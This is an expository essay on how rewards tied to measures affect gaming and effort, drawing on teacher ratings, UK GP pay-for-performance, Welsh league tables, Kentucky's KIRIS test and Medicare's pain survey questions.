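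The University of Southern California (USC) also changed less than the first reports suggested. Higher Ed Dive reported in 2018 that tenure and promotion reviews would no longer use student ratings, though professors would still use them to improve their courses. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations. Here’s How* (2019) reports that USC clarified the policy after faculty commented. The university moved largely to peer review and kept student ratings as one part of measuring student engagement. In *Teaching Evaluations Update*, Bar-Cohen (2018) circulated the administration's reasons, including bias against women and research that found no correlation between ratings and learning.

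Neither university's account of its reform includes any measured effect on teaching, learning or the ratings themselves. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because both universities changed the measure along with its consequences. USC rewrote its questionnaire to remove vague items, added guidance for students on giving professional feedback, and offered departments new tools for peer review.

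### Does feedback alone improve teaching?

The best case for formative-only ratings is that teachers will learn from them. Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Teachers Respond to Student Feedback*, tested this at a large Dutch vocational school where teachers earned a flat wage and had never received individual student ratings at the school. Students rated all the teachers on 19 statements, and a randomly chosen half of the teachers received their results. A year later, new classes rated the 242 teachers who remained. Those who had received feedback scored 0.04 points higher than the others on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.06 to 0.15, rules out a large average benefit.

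Feedback did lead to significant improvement among teachers who had rated themselves much higher than their students had. Before the experiment, teachers rated themselves 4.60 on average, while students rated them 4.12. Teachers whose self-ratings matched their students' ratings did not change, which is plausible, since they had learned nothing new. The improvement came entirely from female teachers, although Buurman and colleagues looked for a sex difference only after the fact and call that result exploratory. They also cite an earlier study by Centra of about 350 teachers at five American colleges, which likewise found little effect on average and larger gains among teachers who had overrated themselves.

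In the Dutch experiment, the teachers' managers also saw the results, which a strict formative-only rule would not allow. The school had no standardised tests, so the experiment measured improvement only by further student ratings. It also compared feedback with no feedback, rather than with high stakes, so it cannot show what teachers would do if a university removed stakes they were used to. The best evidence on the effects of removing such stakes comes from British doctors.

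### Paying general practices by indicator

In April 2004 the British government introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid general practices partly by their scores on more than 150 indicators. A typical indicator was the percentage of a practice's diabetic patients who had had a foot check. The payments made up 20–25% of practice income, a large share for such a scheme. The government later removed many indicators, and Scotland ended the payments altogether in 2016, so researchers could study both the start and the end of the incentives.

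In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies, 11 of which had enough data for a numerical comparison. For most indicators, they extended the trend from before payments began or ended and compared it with what practices then recorded. The median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its earlier trend one year after payments began, but only 0.7 points above it after three years. One year after payments ended, the median indicator was 10.7 points below trend, and after three years it was 12.8 points below.

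| Type of indicator | Example | 1 year after payments began | 3 years after | 1 year after payments ended | 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple process | Recording blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex process | Screening diabetic patients' eyes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcome | Blood pressure under control | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
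| Treatment | Flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

The figures, from Ho and colleagues, are median changes in percentage points relative to the earlier trend. Complex processes, which a doctor usually can't fit into an ordinary appointment, gained most from payment. When payments ended, complex processes lost most and treatments lost least.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, though they make ending the payments look far more harmful than starting them was beneficial. Recorded quality was already rising before 2004, thanks to new guidelines and other programmes, and the method assumes it would have kept rising at the same rate. For some indicators the predicted score is then above 100%, and Ho and colleagues left those out of the three-year figures. Scores were steady before the withdrawals, so a fall is easier to interpret. The two sets also cover different indicators.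 For 14 groups of indicators with data on both changes, the median gain three years after payments began was 1.4 points and the median loss three years after they ended was 3.9. The loss is still larger than the gain, but the difference is much smaller than in the separate sets of figures.

Some of the asymmetry may be real. Ho and colleagues suggest that outside payment may have weakened the doctors' own motivation to keep up quality. If so, a bonus becomes harder to remove once it is in place, because people are less willing to do the work without it. The review does not test that explanation, and a practice that had organised its clinics and reminders around the payments might stop running those clinics and sending those reminders for practical reasons.

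### Scotland after 2016

In most withdrawal studies, something else may have changed at the same time. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem by comparing Scotland with England, where payments continued. It followed 16 indicators from 2013–14 to 2018–19, starting with 979 practices in Scotland and 7,921 in England, and measured how much further Scottish scores fell than English ones.

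One year after the payments ended, Scotland had fallen significantly behind on 12 of the 16 indicators, and after three years it was significantly behind on 10. The biggest gap at three years, 40 percentage points, was in care plans for patients with mental illness. Foot screening for diabetic patients was 23 points behind, and blood pressure control was between 13 and 19 points behind in several groups of patients. Flu vaccination and anti-clotting treatment for patients with heart disease did not differ significantly.

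*The role of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, a review of the scheme's effect on long-term conditions, had not expected this. It found no convincing evidence that the scheme improved care, and judged that standards were unlikely to drop much after abolition because the activities had become firmly embedded in practice. If the activities did continue, many practices must have stopped recording them.

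Morales and colleagues worked from what practices recorded, and in the University of Edinburgh's *Ending GP performance pay linked to care quality drop*, the researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether care was not given or just not recorded. Practices recorded mental health care plans by ticking a box, so the 40-point fall may partly mean that doctors stopped ticking it. Even blood pressure control, which sounds like a medical outcome, depends on recording, because the scheme counted patients with no reading as having blood pressure that was too high.

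Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, measures 90 of them and finds it under control in 72. Its score is 72%. If it measures only 75 the next year and finds the same proportion under control, its score drops 12 points to 60%. That fall is about as large as the ones in Scotland, even though no patient's blood pressure has changed.

The results partly fit this explanation. The falls were largest where recording was a separate task, and there was no fall for anti-clotting drugs, where writing the prescription normally leaves a record. But foot screening takes time and is easy to put off, so the same pattern would appear if practices really had dropped the most laborious work. A fall in recording can also do harm, because a doctor without a reading cannot notice that a patient's blood pressure has risen.

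The same doubt applies to the gains when payments began. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings were systematically lower when they counted toward payment than at other times of the year, which looks like gaming. Outcomes that practices did not report for payment were mixed. For the conditions the scheme covered, hospital admissions that good primary care can often prevent fell by about 8% relative to other admissions by the third year, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than in comparable countries. So the payments probably produced some real work, and Scotland probably lost some, but in both cases less than the scores showed.

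Scotland abolished the scheme in order to cut bureaucracy and give doctors more time for patients, and the 16 indicators would not capture either benefit. Some evidence suggests that the payments had displaced other work. The one study that tracked unpaid indicators followed 19 of them. They were no different from their earlier trend a year after the scheme began, but 1.9 points below it after three years. Patients also reported slightly less continuity of care. If ending the payments reversed these declines, part of the loss on the 16 indicators was worth accepting. The Edinburgh researchers say they could not examine whether it did.

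### School league tables in Wales

Exam results avoid the recording problem. From 1992 the government published yearly tables of exam results for every secondary school in England and Wales. Newspapers used them to rank schools, mainly by the percentage of pupils with at least five good grades in their GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing the tables. Pupils still sat the same kind of exams and needed the grades as much as before, and inspections continued. Wales had therefore lowered the pressure on schools without changing the measure.

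Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared pupils who took their exams before the decision with pupils who chose their exam subjects after it. They subtracted the change in England from the change in Wales. Relative to England, Welsh pupils lost an average of 1.92 GCSE grades in total across their subjects, and the share with five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points per school. These effects are modest for an individual pupil, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but sizeable for a policy that costs so little. Burgess and colleagues liken them to optimistic estimates of the benefit from cutting class sizes by about 30%.

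Burgess and colleagues examined one measure that the tables had published and one that they had not. If schools had merely been gaming the published figure, for instance by concentrating on pupils just short of a fifth good pass, ending the tables should have reduced that figure and left the other largely unchanged. Both fell by similar amounts. This is better evidence of lost effort than the Scottish indicators provide, because exam grades, unlike those indicators, do not depend on the school's own record-keeping.

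The Welsh evidence still comes from exams, and a school that drills its pupils in exam technique will raise its results on unpublished exam measures as well as published ones. Burgess and colleagues recognise that without league tables teachers might turn from test scores toward broader education, which their data would not show. English schools also stayed under pressure throughout. If they kept getting better at exam technique, the gap between the two countries would have widened even with no change in Welsh teaching.

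The losses were also uneven. Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect. Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results* reports that pupils in the worst-performing quarter lost three grades relative to England, and that the effect was strongest in schools with the most pupils eligible for free school meals. One would expect this pattern if the tables worked through embarrassment, since they would do little to embarrass a school near the top. Wales did not get less sorting of pupils in return. Burgess and colleagues found no systematic change in sorting by ability or social class after the tables ended, although critics had argued that league tables increase both because better-off parents use them to pick schools.

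Wales reversed the policy in 2011, partly because of publicity for these findings, according to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*.

### Weighing candour against effort

The evidence of gains and the evidence of losses come from different kinds of score. Student ratings are largely satisfaction scores, as they record what students thought of a course. A manager's appraisal is also an opinion, but it concerns how well someone does a job rather than the manager's own satisfaction. The general practice indicators and the GCSE results are not satisfaction scores, and nobody rates the doctor or the school, so lowering the stakes cannot make ratings more candid. It could still reduce gaming and leave more time for unmeasured work, but the studies in Scotland and Wales had little or no data on either.

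The results from Scotland and Wales therefore don't show that teaching will get worse if universities stop using student ratings for promotion. The pressure there seems to have produced more foot checks and exam preparation, which are at least partly useful work. Lecturers may please students through useful work, such as returning essays promptly, or through lenient grading. Removing the stakes will reduce useful effort if they mostly do such work, but if they mostly grade leniently, the university will lose little and may gain. The studies of student ratings above don't settle this, because none removed existing stakes and then measured teaching by something other than ratings. Closer comparisons come from private feedback in an online labour market and the capped weight of patient surveys in Medicare's payments to hospitals.

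An institution can lose less by lowering the pressure on only some measures. In the general practice scheme, the median treatment indicator had fallen by less than 3 points three years after payments ended, while the median complex process had fallen by 46. A government that had stopped paying only for treatments would have risked much less. It could not have used high scores to choose which payments to stop, because the size of the fall after withdrawal had no correlation with the earlier score. Ho and colleagues found that payments had achieved least where performance was already high, which might suggest that doctors with high scores would do the work anyway, but a high score can also mean that the payment keeps them doing it.

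Often the only way to find out what is gained and lost is to lower the stakes and keep measuring. Scotland kept collecting some of its indicators for three years after it stopped paying for them, which made the Edinburgh study possible. The Edinburgh researchers recommend doing the same whenever an incentive ends. Ho and colleagues would go further and measure quality independently of the records that practices submit for payment. In Scotland, that could have meant checking the feet of a sample of diabetic patients.

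## Does a better measure stay better once rewards depend on it?

A measure can be better when an institution adopts it and then get worse as people learn how it works. Kentucky's school test of the 1990s was unusually well designed, yet scores on it rose several times as fast as the state's scores on a national test that schools had little reason to prepare for. In England, the patient survey that the government used to set payments to family doctors was statistically precise, but the payments lasted only about four years.

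### Kentucky's test worth teaching to

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new school test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Teachers at schools that improved enough received money, and schools that did badly faced sanctions. The designers expected teachers to teach to the test, so they tried to build a test worth teaching to. Pupils wrote out most of their answers instead of picking them from a list. FairTest, a group usually critical of standardised tests, praises this feature in *Kentucky's Assessment Program* and recalls having rated the programme as one of the best in the country.

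KIRIS scores rose quickly. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1998) examined how much of the rise was real learning. They compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that doesn't affect any school's rewards. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-graders' mathematics scores rose by about 0.61 standard deviations on KIRIS and 0.17 on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while NAEP scores did not rise.

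The gap suggests inflation because Kentucky wanted children to get better at mathematics, not just at KIRIS, and a child who has learned more mathematics should do better on any reasonable test of it. If NAEP captured all the real improvement, about 72% of the KIRIS gain in mathematics was inflation.

That figure is only a rough guide, since two good tests of the same subject can differ in what they cover. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, warn that even meaningful gains will not carry over completely to another test, so the comparison is useful only when the gap is very large. Kentucky's gap is probably large enough. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, recount that a panel convened by NAEP's governing board was far more lenient, deciding that any growth on NAEP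 should be enough to confirm growth on a state test. By that standard, NAEP would have confirmed Kentucky's mathematics gains, although the state test showed 3.6 times as much improvement as NAEP did.

In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers described both broad changes in their teaching and focused test preparation. They attributed the early gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

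Some real improvement may have come later. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that Kentucky's fourth-graders read significantly better on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994. Officials first had to check that the state had not produced the gain by leaving more pupils with disabilities out of the test, which shows that low-stakes tests need checking too. The gain shows that inflated scores and real learning can occur in the same schools, though it doesn't show that KIRIS caused the improvement.

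*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the usual explanation for inflated test scores and attributes them to lax security, whatever the stakes. Security surely matters, since a teacher who has seen the questions can drill students on the answers. But a teacher can also prepare students for a secure test if its questions closely resemble last year's, and has more reason to do so when money depends on the result.

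Education Week (1998) obtained a draft review of KIRIS. The reviewers wanted changes to the test and said they would be "uncomfortable" attaching rewards and sanctions to it without those changes. They did not recommend scrapping it, but the legislature replaced it later that year.

### How scores on a good test become inflated

A test can cover only a small part of a subject. This does little harm when the stakes are low, because pupils who are good at the tested part are usually good at the rest. High stakes give teachers a reason to favour the tested part, which weakens that link. Koretz and Béguin describe two ways this inflates scores, which they call reallocation and coaching.

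Reallocation means moving teaching time toward the topics that the test covers. Suppose mathematics consists of ten equally important topics, six of which appear on the test every year. Pupils start at 50% on all ten. Their teachers then spend more time on the six and less on the other four, so pupils reach 65% on the tested topics and fall to 40% on the rest. The test score rises by 15 points, but average performance across the subject rises by only 5. The test measures each topic it covers accurately, but it overstates the improvement in mathematics because the six topics no longer represent the other four.

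Koretz and Béguin use two sets of weights to describe the same problem. A topic's test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that topic changes. Its inference weight is how much the topic matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. In the example, each tested topic has a test weight of one-sixth and an inference weight of one-tenth, while each untested topic has a test weight of zero. A teacher who wants a higher score will prioritize topics by their test weights.

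Coaching exploits details of the test that hardly matter to the subject. For example, if a test writer always draws graphs with a positive slope, pupils may practise only those. Koretz and Béguin found a commercial guide to the Massachusetts tenth-grade test that told pupils to memorise the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. The test's questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally needed whole-number answers, so a pupil could get them right without understanding the theorem. Written answers, which Kentucky favoured, prevent some tricks, such as eliminating the wrong options, but the guide used to mark them can become predictable too. One teacher said that only what is in such marking guides gets done.

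Questions recur partly because writing new ones takes time, money and imagination. Testing agencies also deliberately repeat some questions, called linking items, in consecutive years so that they can compare the results and tell whether pupils have improved or the test has become easier.

Coaching can distort that comparison. Suppose pupils answered 60% of all questions correctly last year. This year they answer 60% of the new questions correctly but 66% of the repeated ones, because their teachers drilled that kind of question. The agency assumes the repeated questions are as hard as they were last year, so it concludes that pupils have improved and that the new questions are harder than the ones they replaced. It then raises scores to compensate, even though the results on the new questions were evidence that pupils had not improved.

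### Hiding an audit inside the test

Koretz and Béguin propose including audit items, which are questions designed to be hard to prepare for. A content audit item covers part of the subject that the test usually omits, such as one of the four neglected topics in the example above. A style audit item covers a familiar topic in an unfamiliar form. If scores rise much faster on the ordinary questions than on the audit items, that suggests score inflation.

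Audit items avoid several problems with NAEP. Pupils answer both kinds of question at the same sitting, so they have similar reasons to try hard, and the state doesn't have to wait for a federal test that covers only three grades and doesn't run every year. Audit items might also discourage coaching, since a teacher who expects them has less to gain from drilling the usual forms.

The main difficulty is deciding when to add audit items. If the agency includes them from the first year, it can measure how hard they are before anyone has coached for the test. But its staff must guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers see the audit items from the start. If it waits two years, it can study the preparation books and write items that target the coaching teachers actually use. But it then has no baseline from before the coaching began, so it cannot tell how much inflation has already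 occurred. It can still compare schools, for instance by checking whether the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions is largest where overall scores have risen fastest.

Koretz and Barron tried an early version of that comparison in Kentucky, where the KIRIS tests reused some questions. If schools with big gains had drilled old questions, their pupils should have found new ones relatively hard. Reading results didn't show this pattern, but three of four comparisons in mathematics showed it to a modest degree. This method probably understated the problem, because the new questions resembled the old ones and pupils could apply the same coaching to both.

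*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first proper trials, three studies that put audit items into mathematics tests in three grades, where earlier research had already documented inflation. In many of the trials, the audit worked as intended. The gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had scored just below the "Proficient" mark the year before. Schools have the most reason to drill those pupils, so the result is encouraging. Several other comparisons found nothing, although the studies' biases made inflation harder to detect. The studies tested whether audit items can detect inflation, so they don't show that the items prevent it.

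An audit also needs a sponsor willing to receive bad news. Koretz and Béguin point out that teachers and officials all want large score gains, and that an audit can only leave those gains unchanged or reduce them. They conclude that using one requires either a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in the gains.

### Paying doctors by patient survey

The English GP Patient Survey had a different weakness. From 2007 the government paid general practices partly according to what patients said about getting appointments. In 2009 it moved these payments into the Quality and Outcomes Framework and tied £68 million to two questions, one about getting an appointment quickly and one about booking ahead. Many practices received less than they expected and appealed, arguing that too few patients had answered and that those who did were unrepresentative.

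The sums at stake were moderate. Robinson, writing for practice managers, cites an estimate by the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, that about 3,000 practices had lost money, some as much as £15,000. Kmietowicz (2009), in *Use of patient survey to award funds to practices sparks controversy*, reports the BMA's complaint that the payments took no account of how many people had responded.

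In *Reliability of patient responses in pay for performance schemes* (2009), Roland, Elliott and colleagues checked these objections against 2.2 million survey responses from 8,273 practices. Only 38% of patients who received the survey answered it, and young people, men and people in deprived areas were under-represented. Practices with higher response rates scored slightly better, but almost all of that relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences in the practices' patients. They found little evidence that a low response rate itself disadvantaged a practice. They left open whether practices with different kinds of patients could be compared fairly, which a larger sample would not settle.

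The scores were also reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in practices' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance in who answered. It was 93.2% for quick appointments and 95.0% for booking ahead. Roland and colleagues treat 70% as acceptable in general and 80–90% as preferable when money is at stake, so the average practice met the higher standard. About 3% of practices had too few responses to reach 90%, and the doctors' objection had some merit for those practices.

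### Precise enough for feedback or for pay

The number of answers a practice needs depends on what the score is for. The standard formula is

reliability = n·ρ / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of answers and ρ (rho) is the share of variation in individual answers that comes from differences between practices. For quick appointments, ρ was only 0.079, because patients of the same practice often disagreed. With the average of 160 answers, the formula gives the reported 93%. A practice would need about 27 answers to reach 70% reliability, 47 to reach 80% and 105 to reach 90%. So a survey that is good enough to tell doctors roughly how they are doing may need to be about four times as large before it is good enough to set their pay.

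The effect of survey error on pay also depends on the payment formula. Suppose that 80% of a practice's patients can get a quick appointment. With 160 answers, the survey result will typically be off by about three percentage points. This matters little if a doctor uses the result as feedback, since 77% and 83% would probably lead to the same scheduling decisions. But if a bonus rises steadily from nothing at 70% to its full amount at 90%, a three-point error moves the practice's pay by 15% of the full bonus. If the range is 75% to 85% instead, the same error moves pay by 30% of the full bonus. With a single pass mark at 80%, whether this practice gets the whole bonus or none of it depends on chance.

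Something similar happened in England, where Roland and colleagues found that a 2009 change to the payment formula increased the average effect of chance on payments, although the survey itself was reliable. The formula also included factors unrelated to appointments. Iacobucci reported in *Patient survey deals GPs double pay blow* that practices could qualify for easier thresholds by vaccinating 50.7% of their at-risk patients under 65 against swine flu. Two practices with identical survey results could therefore receive different payments. The doctors were partly right that the payments were unfair, but the formula was more to blame than the survey.

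Roland and colleagues suggest that large payments may also have made practices concentrate on technical faults in the survey, which would reduce its value for improving care. Stirling reports that the share of patients who said they could get a consultation within two working days fell from 84% in 2008–09 to 80% the following year, and the share who said they could book ahead fell from 76% to 71%. Swine flu may have contributed, so the fall doesn't prove that the payments had no effect. In Kentucky, by contrast, scores rose implausibly fast.

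The payments ended in April 2011 because the government had changed its priorities, rather than because of any finding that the scores had become unreliable. It had stopped managing practices against access targets the year before, and Iacobucci reported that it then agreed to drop the two indicators that depended on those targets. According to Iacobucci's account of the new contract, the government moved most of the money freed by this and other cuts to hospital referrals, emergency admissions and prescribing. It kept the survey to monitor the health service nationally.

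### One measure for rewards and another for information

Derek Neal, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that governments should not expect one test to work both for rewarding teachers and for tracking what pupils know. Tracking requires results that are comparable from year to year, so the test has to keep a similar form and repeat some questions. That repetition makes it worthwhile for teachers to coach pupils for the test. He proposes using one test for rewards, which can change completely every year, and a second test with no rewards attached, which stays comparable.

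The test used for rewards can change so much because it doesn't need to show whether pupils are improving over time. Under pay for percentile, a scheme Neal developed with Gadi Barlevy, each pupil competes with pupils at other schools who had the same record the year before. The share of them that the pupil outscores, say 60%, counts toward the teacher's bonus. Only the ranking matters, so it doesn't matter whether this year's test is harder than last year's, and the agency needs no linking items. Koretz and Béguin think it impractical to make a whole test unpredictable, partly because results would be hard to link and partly because writing so many new questions would be a huge task. Pay for percentile removes the linking problem but not the work of writing new questions.

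Rankings cannot show whether pupils as a whole are learning more, because they show only relative position. The second test measures that, and it doesn't have to cover everyone. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) note that NAEP typically samples about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools for each state, subject and grade. A sample of that size can describe a state, but most schools get no score of their own and so have little reason to prepare for the test.

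The usual objection is that pupils may not try on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin take this seriously, and they know of one high school trial in which most pupils left the difficult written questions blank. If pupils make equally little effort every year, their scores will be too low but the trend will still be right. For example, if low effort always lowers scores by 10 points, a real rise from 60 to 65 appears as a rise from 50 to 55. The trend becomes misleading if effort changes. If pupils grow tired of tests and lose 15 points in the second year, the measured score stays at 50, and anyone checking for inflation would wrongly blame coaching. Koretz and Béguin think the risk is greatest among older pupils, so it is a weaker explanation for the gap among Kentucky's fourth-graders.

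Audit items inside the rewarded test largely avoid this objection. But they are less independent of the rewards, since teachers can study them once they have appeared. A state could use audit items to catch coaching and an occasional outside test to check those items.

Teachers or doctors may also ignore results that have no consequences. *Improving patient experience in primary care*, a research programme on patient feedback, found that surveys were valuable for monitoring national trends but that GPs rarely used the results to improve their practices. This is a problem if the second measure is supposed to change behaviour, but in Neal's arrangement the first measure provides the incentive and the second only has to show the government whether the incentive is working.

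### Which improvements last

Surveying 160 patients reduces random error as much in a survey's tenth year as in its first, but it doesn't protect the score from gaming. If Kentucky had tested twice as many pupils, it would have estimated an inflated gain more precisely. Greater precision can even make the problem worse if an institution responds by raising the stakes, because people then have more to gain from gaming the score.

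Making a score harder to game addresses the right problem, but the benefit of a single redesign is likely to fade. The formal model of gaming treats manipulability as a fixed number, but on a real test it rises as teachers learn what to expect. Kentucky's written questions were harder to coach for than multiple-choice ones, yet teachers still found ways to prepare pupils for them. The benefit lasts longer if the agency keeps writing questions in new forms or rotating the audit items, so that teachers have more trouble predicting them. The agency has to pay for this work every year. Somebody who doesn't benefit from rising scores should decide whether the work is good enough.

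## What happened where the same institution tried both?

Medicare, an online labour market and the British authorities responsible for the National Student Survey have each tried both remedies on the same kind of rating. The labour market gives the clearest result. Employers' answers spread out much more widely when the rating scale used words instead of numbers, while telling employers that an answer would not count made no detectable difference. But ratings on the site had gradually risen once they began to count, so the new scale might not have stayed informative for long. Medicare and the British authorities changed several things at once and measured little afterwards, so it is harder to tell which remedy did more in those cases.

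| Case | Change in pressure | Change in the measure | Effect on the ratings | Effect on the underlying work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's pain questions | Pain stopped counting toward payment from fiscal 2018 | New wording in 2018, no pain questions from October 2019 | Unknown | No study of prescribing after the change |
| Online labour market | Private ratings began to count in 2015; a note in a 2018 trial said an answer would not count | Verbal labels instead of numbers, in the same trial | Upward creep after 2015; wide spread with labels; no effect from the note | Not measured |
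| National Student Survey | Half the former weight in a government teaching award from 2017 | No overall satisfaction question in England from 2023 | No isolated effect | No isolated effect |

### A small payment for pain control

Medicare is the US public health insurance scheme, mainly for people over 65. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, requires most general hospitals to survey a random sample of adult patients after they go home. *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (2016), a CMS webinar for hospitals, describes the survey's pain questions. Patients who had needed pain medicine, 73% of the total, said how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. CMS has published hospitals' scores since 2008 and began counting them toward payment in 2012, under a scheme called Hospital Value-Based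 Purchasing.

The scheme capped the weight of pain very tightly. In fiscal 2016 it put 1.75% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments at risk. Patient experience made up 25% of the hospital's total score, and pain was one of eight equally weighted parts of patient experience. The share of payment that depended on pain was therefore

1.75% × 25% × 1/8 = 0.055%.

For a hospital with $100 million in basic payments, about $55,000 depended on the pain score and about $440,000 on the patient experience score as a whole. CMS (2015) lists the rest of the total score as outcomes such as deaths and infections (40%), spending per patient (25%) and clinical procedure (10%). CMS argued in the webinar that with so little money at stake, the scheme gave nobody an incentive to prescribe opioids.

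A cap on what Medicare pays a hospital does not limit how the hospital treats its staff, which makes that conclusion too quick. CMS believed that some hospitals were linking survey answers to individual doctors and nurses, a practice it strongly discouraged but had no power to stop. If a hospital tied 2% of a doctor's pay to pain scores, the doctor's stake would be proportionally more than 35 times the hospital's.

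The scores would also be much less reliable for individual doctors. CMS wants at least 300 completed surveys a year to score a whole hospital, and if 20 doctors share those patients, each has 15. The questions are about "the hospital staff" over the entire stay, not individual doctors, so a slow night nurse might lower a surgeon's score.

Doctors reported feeling pressure. KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* reports that almost half of about 150 doctors surveyed in 2014 said the push for better satisfaction scores encouraged unnecessary or inappropriate treatment. Time's *The Obamacare Quirk That Is Fueling the Opioid Epidemic* cites what seems to be the same survey and reports that over 48% had prescribed opioids inappropriately because of satisfaction questions. The sample is small, and doctors who resented the questions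 may have been more likely to respond. Doctors also had an obvious reason to blame a government satisfaction survey for prescriptions they regretted.

### Did the payments raise scores, or prescriptions?

The payments seem to have done little for patient experience overall. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, summarises a study of 3,452 hospitals between 2008 and 2014. Overall ratings rose by 6.1 percentage points, but most of the rise came before the scheme started, between 2008 and 2010. Hospitals outside the scheme improved about as much as those inside it, and both groups improved faster before its launch than after. The American Hospital Association, in AHA (2017), quotes the researchers as noting that the hospitals with the largest gains also made most of them before the payments began.

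Hospitals may have made the easy improvements first, in which case progress would have slowed with or without payment. Comparing them with exempt hospitals partly accounts for this, since exempt hospitals faced the same slowdown without the incentive. But many small rural hospitals are exempt, and small and rural hospitals improved more than others over the period, so the two groups were on different trends from the start. The incentive, worth less than half a percent of basic payments, seems to have had no effect large enough to detect. The Commonwealth Fund's summary suggests that future schemes may need stronger incentives.

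A weight too small to improve care should also be too small to cause much gaming, but pain may have been an exception. Liu, Gauri and Jindal (2020), in *The Role of Patient Satisfaction in Hospitals’ Medicare Reimbursements*, found that pain management was the only dimension of patient satisfaction that improved in response to the payments. This could be luck, since testing eight independent dimensions at the usual 5% threshold produces at least one significant result about a third of the time even when payment affects none of them. However, doctors had singled out pain long before the analysis, and a chance result was no more likely to fall on pain than on any other dimension.

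Pain is also a plausible score to improve first, because staff can ask about pain more often, respond faster or give stronger drugs, while a hospital can't easily make an old building quieter. The formal model of gaming in an earlier section predicts that people will put the most effort into whatever is easiest to change. But a higher pain score doesn't show which of these things the staff did, and asking about pain more often would be what Medicare wanted.

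Prescribing more opioids does not seem to have raised hospitals' pain scores. Lee, Hu and Brummett (2017), in *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment*, found no correlation between the two among surgical patients in Michigan. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* reports a sample of more than 31,000 patients at 47 hospitals from 2012 to 2014. In the nine hospitals that prescribed least, 69.5% of patients said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the nine that prescribed most, according to AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery*. Adjusting for differences between patients, including earlier opioid use, did not change the result.

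The Michigan study counted the opioids patients collected in the 30 days after leaving hospital, but the survey asked about pain during the stay, so doctors could still have raised the score by giving more opioids on the ward. All the patients also had the same private insurer, so they may not resemble Medicare patients.

*Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* reports that one institution cut its average prescription after hip surgery by 56.5%, from about 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15. Satisfaction with pain control barely changed, from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5. The second group had only 25 patients, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest fall in satisfaction.

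The Liu and Lee studies asked different questions, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues asked whether payment raised pain scores, and Lee and colleagues asked whether hospitals that prescribed more opioids had higher scores. Payment could have raised scores by improving communication, without any effect from opioids. It could also have led doctors to prescribe more opioids in the mistaken belief that this would raise scores. Andrew Kolodny, who directed a doctors' group campaigning for careful opioid prescribing, argues in the KFF Health News report that doctors who think painkillers raise ratings are under real pressure to prescribe them, even if they are wrong. Neither study measured whether payment changed prescribing, which was the actual complaint.

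CMS pointed out that the steepest rise in opioid deaths came in the early 2000s, before its survey existed. This is a good argument against blaming the survey for starting the epidemic, but it doesn't rule out that the survey later made it somewhat worse.

### From less pressure to no questions at all

Medicare began by lowering the pressure. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that it asked CMS to suspend the pain questions from the payment formula, keep asking them and publishing the answers, and return them to the formula after a redesign. According to another AHA notice, CMS proposed in July 2016 to stop basing payment on the questions from fiscal 2018 but continue publishing the answers. In its final decision that November, CMS (2016) stated that there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions affected prescribing, but removed them from the formula to end any financial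 pressure clinicians might feel.

Acting without evidence was defensible because Medicare lost little by dropping the tiny incentive on pain, while an unnecessary opioid prescription can do severe harm. But the change may not have lowered the total pressure on hospitals. CMS expected patient experience to keep its 25% share of the score, so any weight taken off pain had to go to other questions, such as those on nurses' communication or cleanliness.

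CMS still published the pain score, so it did not become purely formative, and a hospital may care more about a bad public score than about $55,000. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the change but had earlier expressed concern that publication itself could contribute to opioid use. Hospitals could also keep comparing individual doctors, since they owned the survey data.

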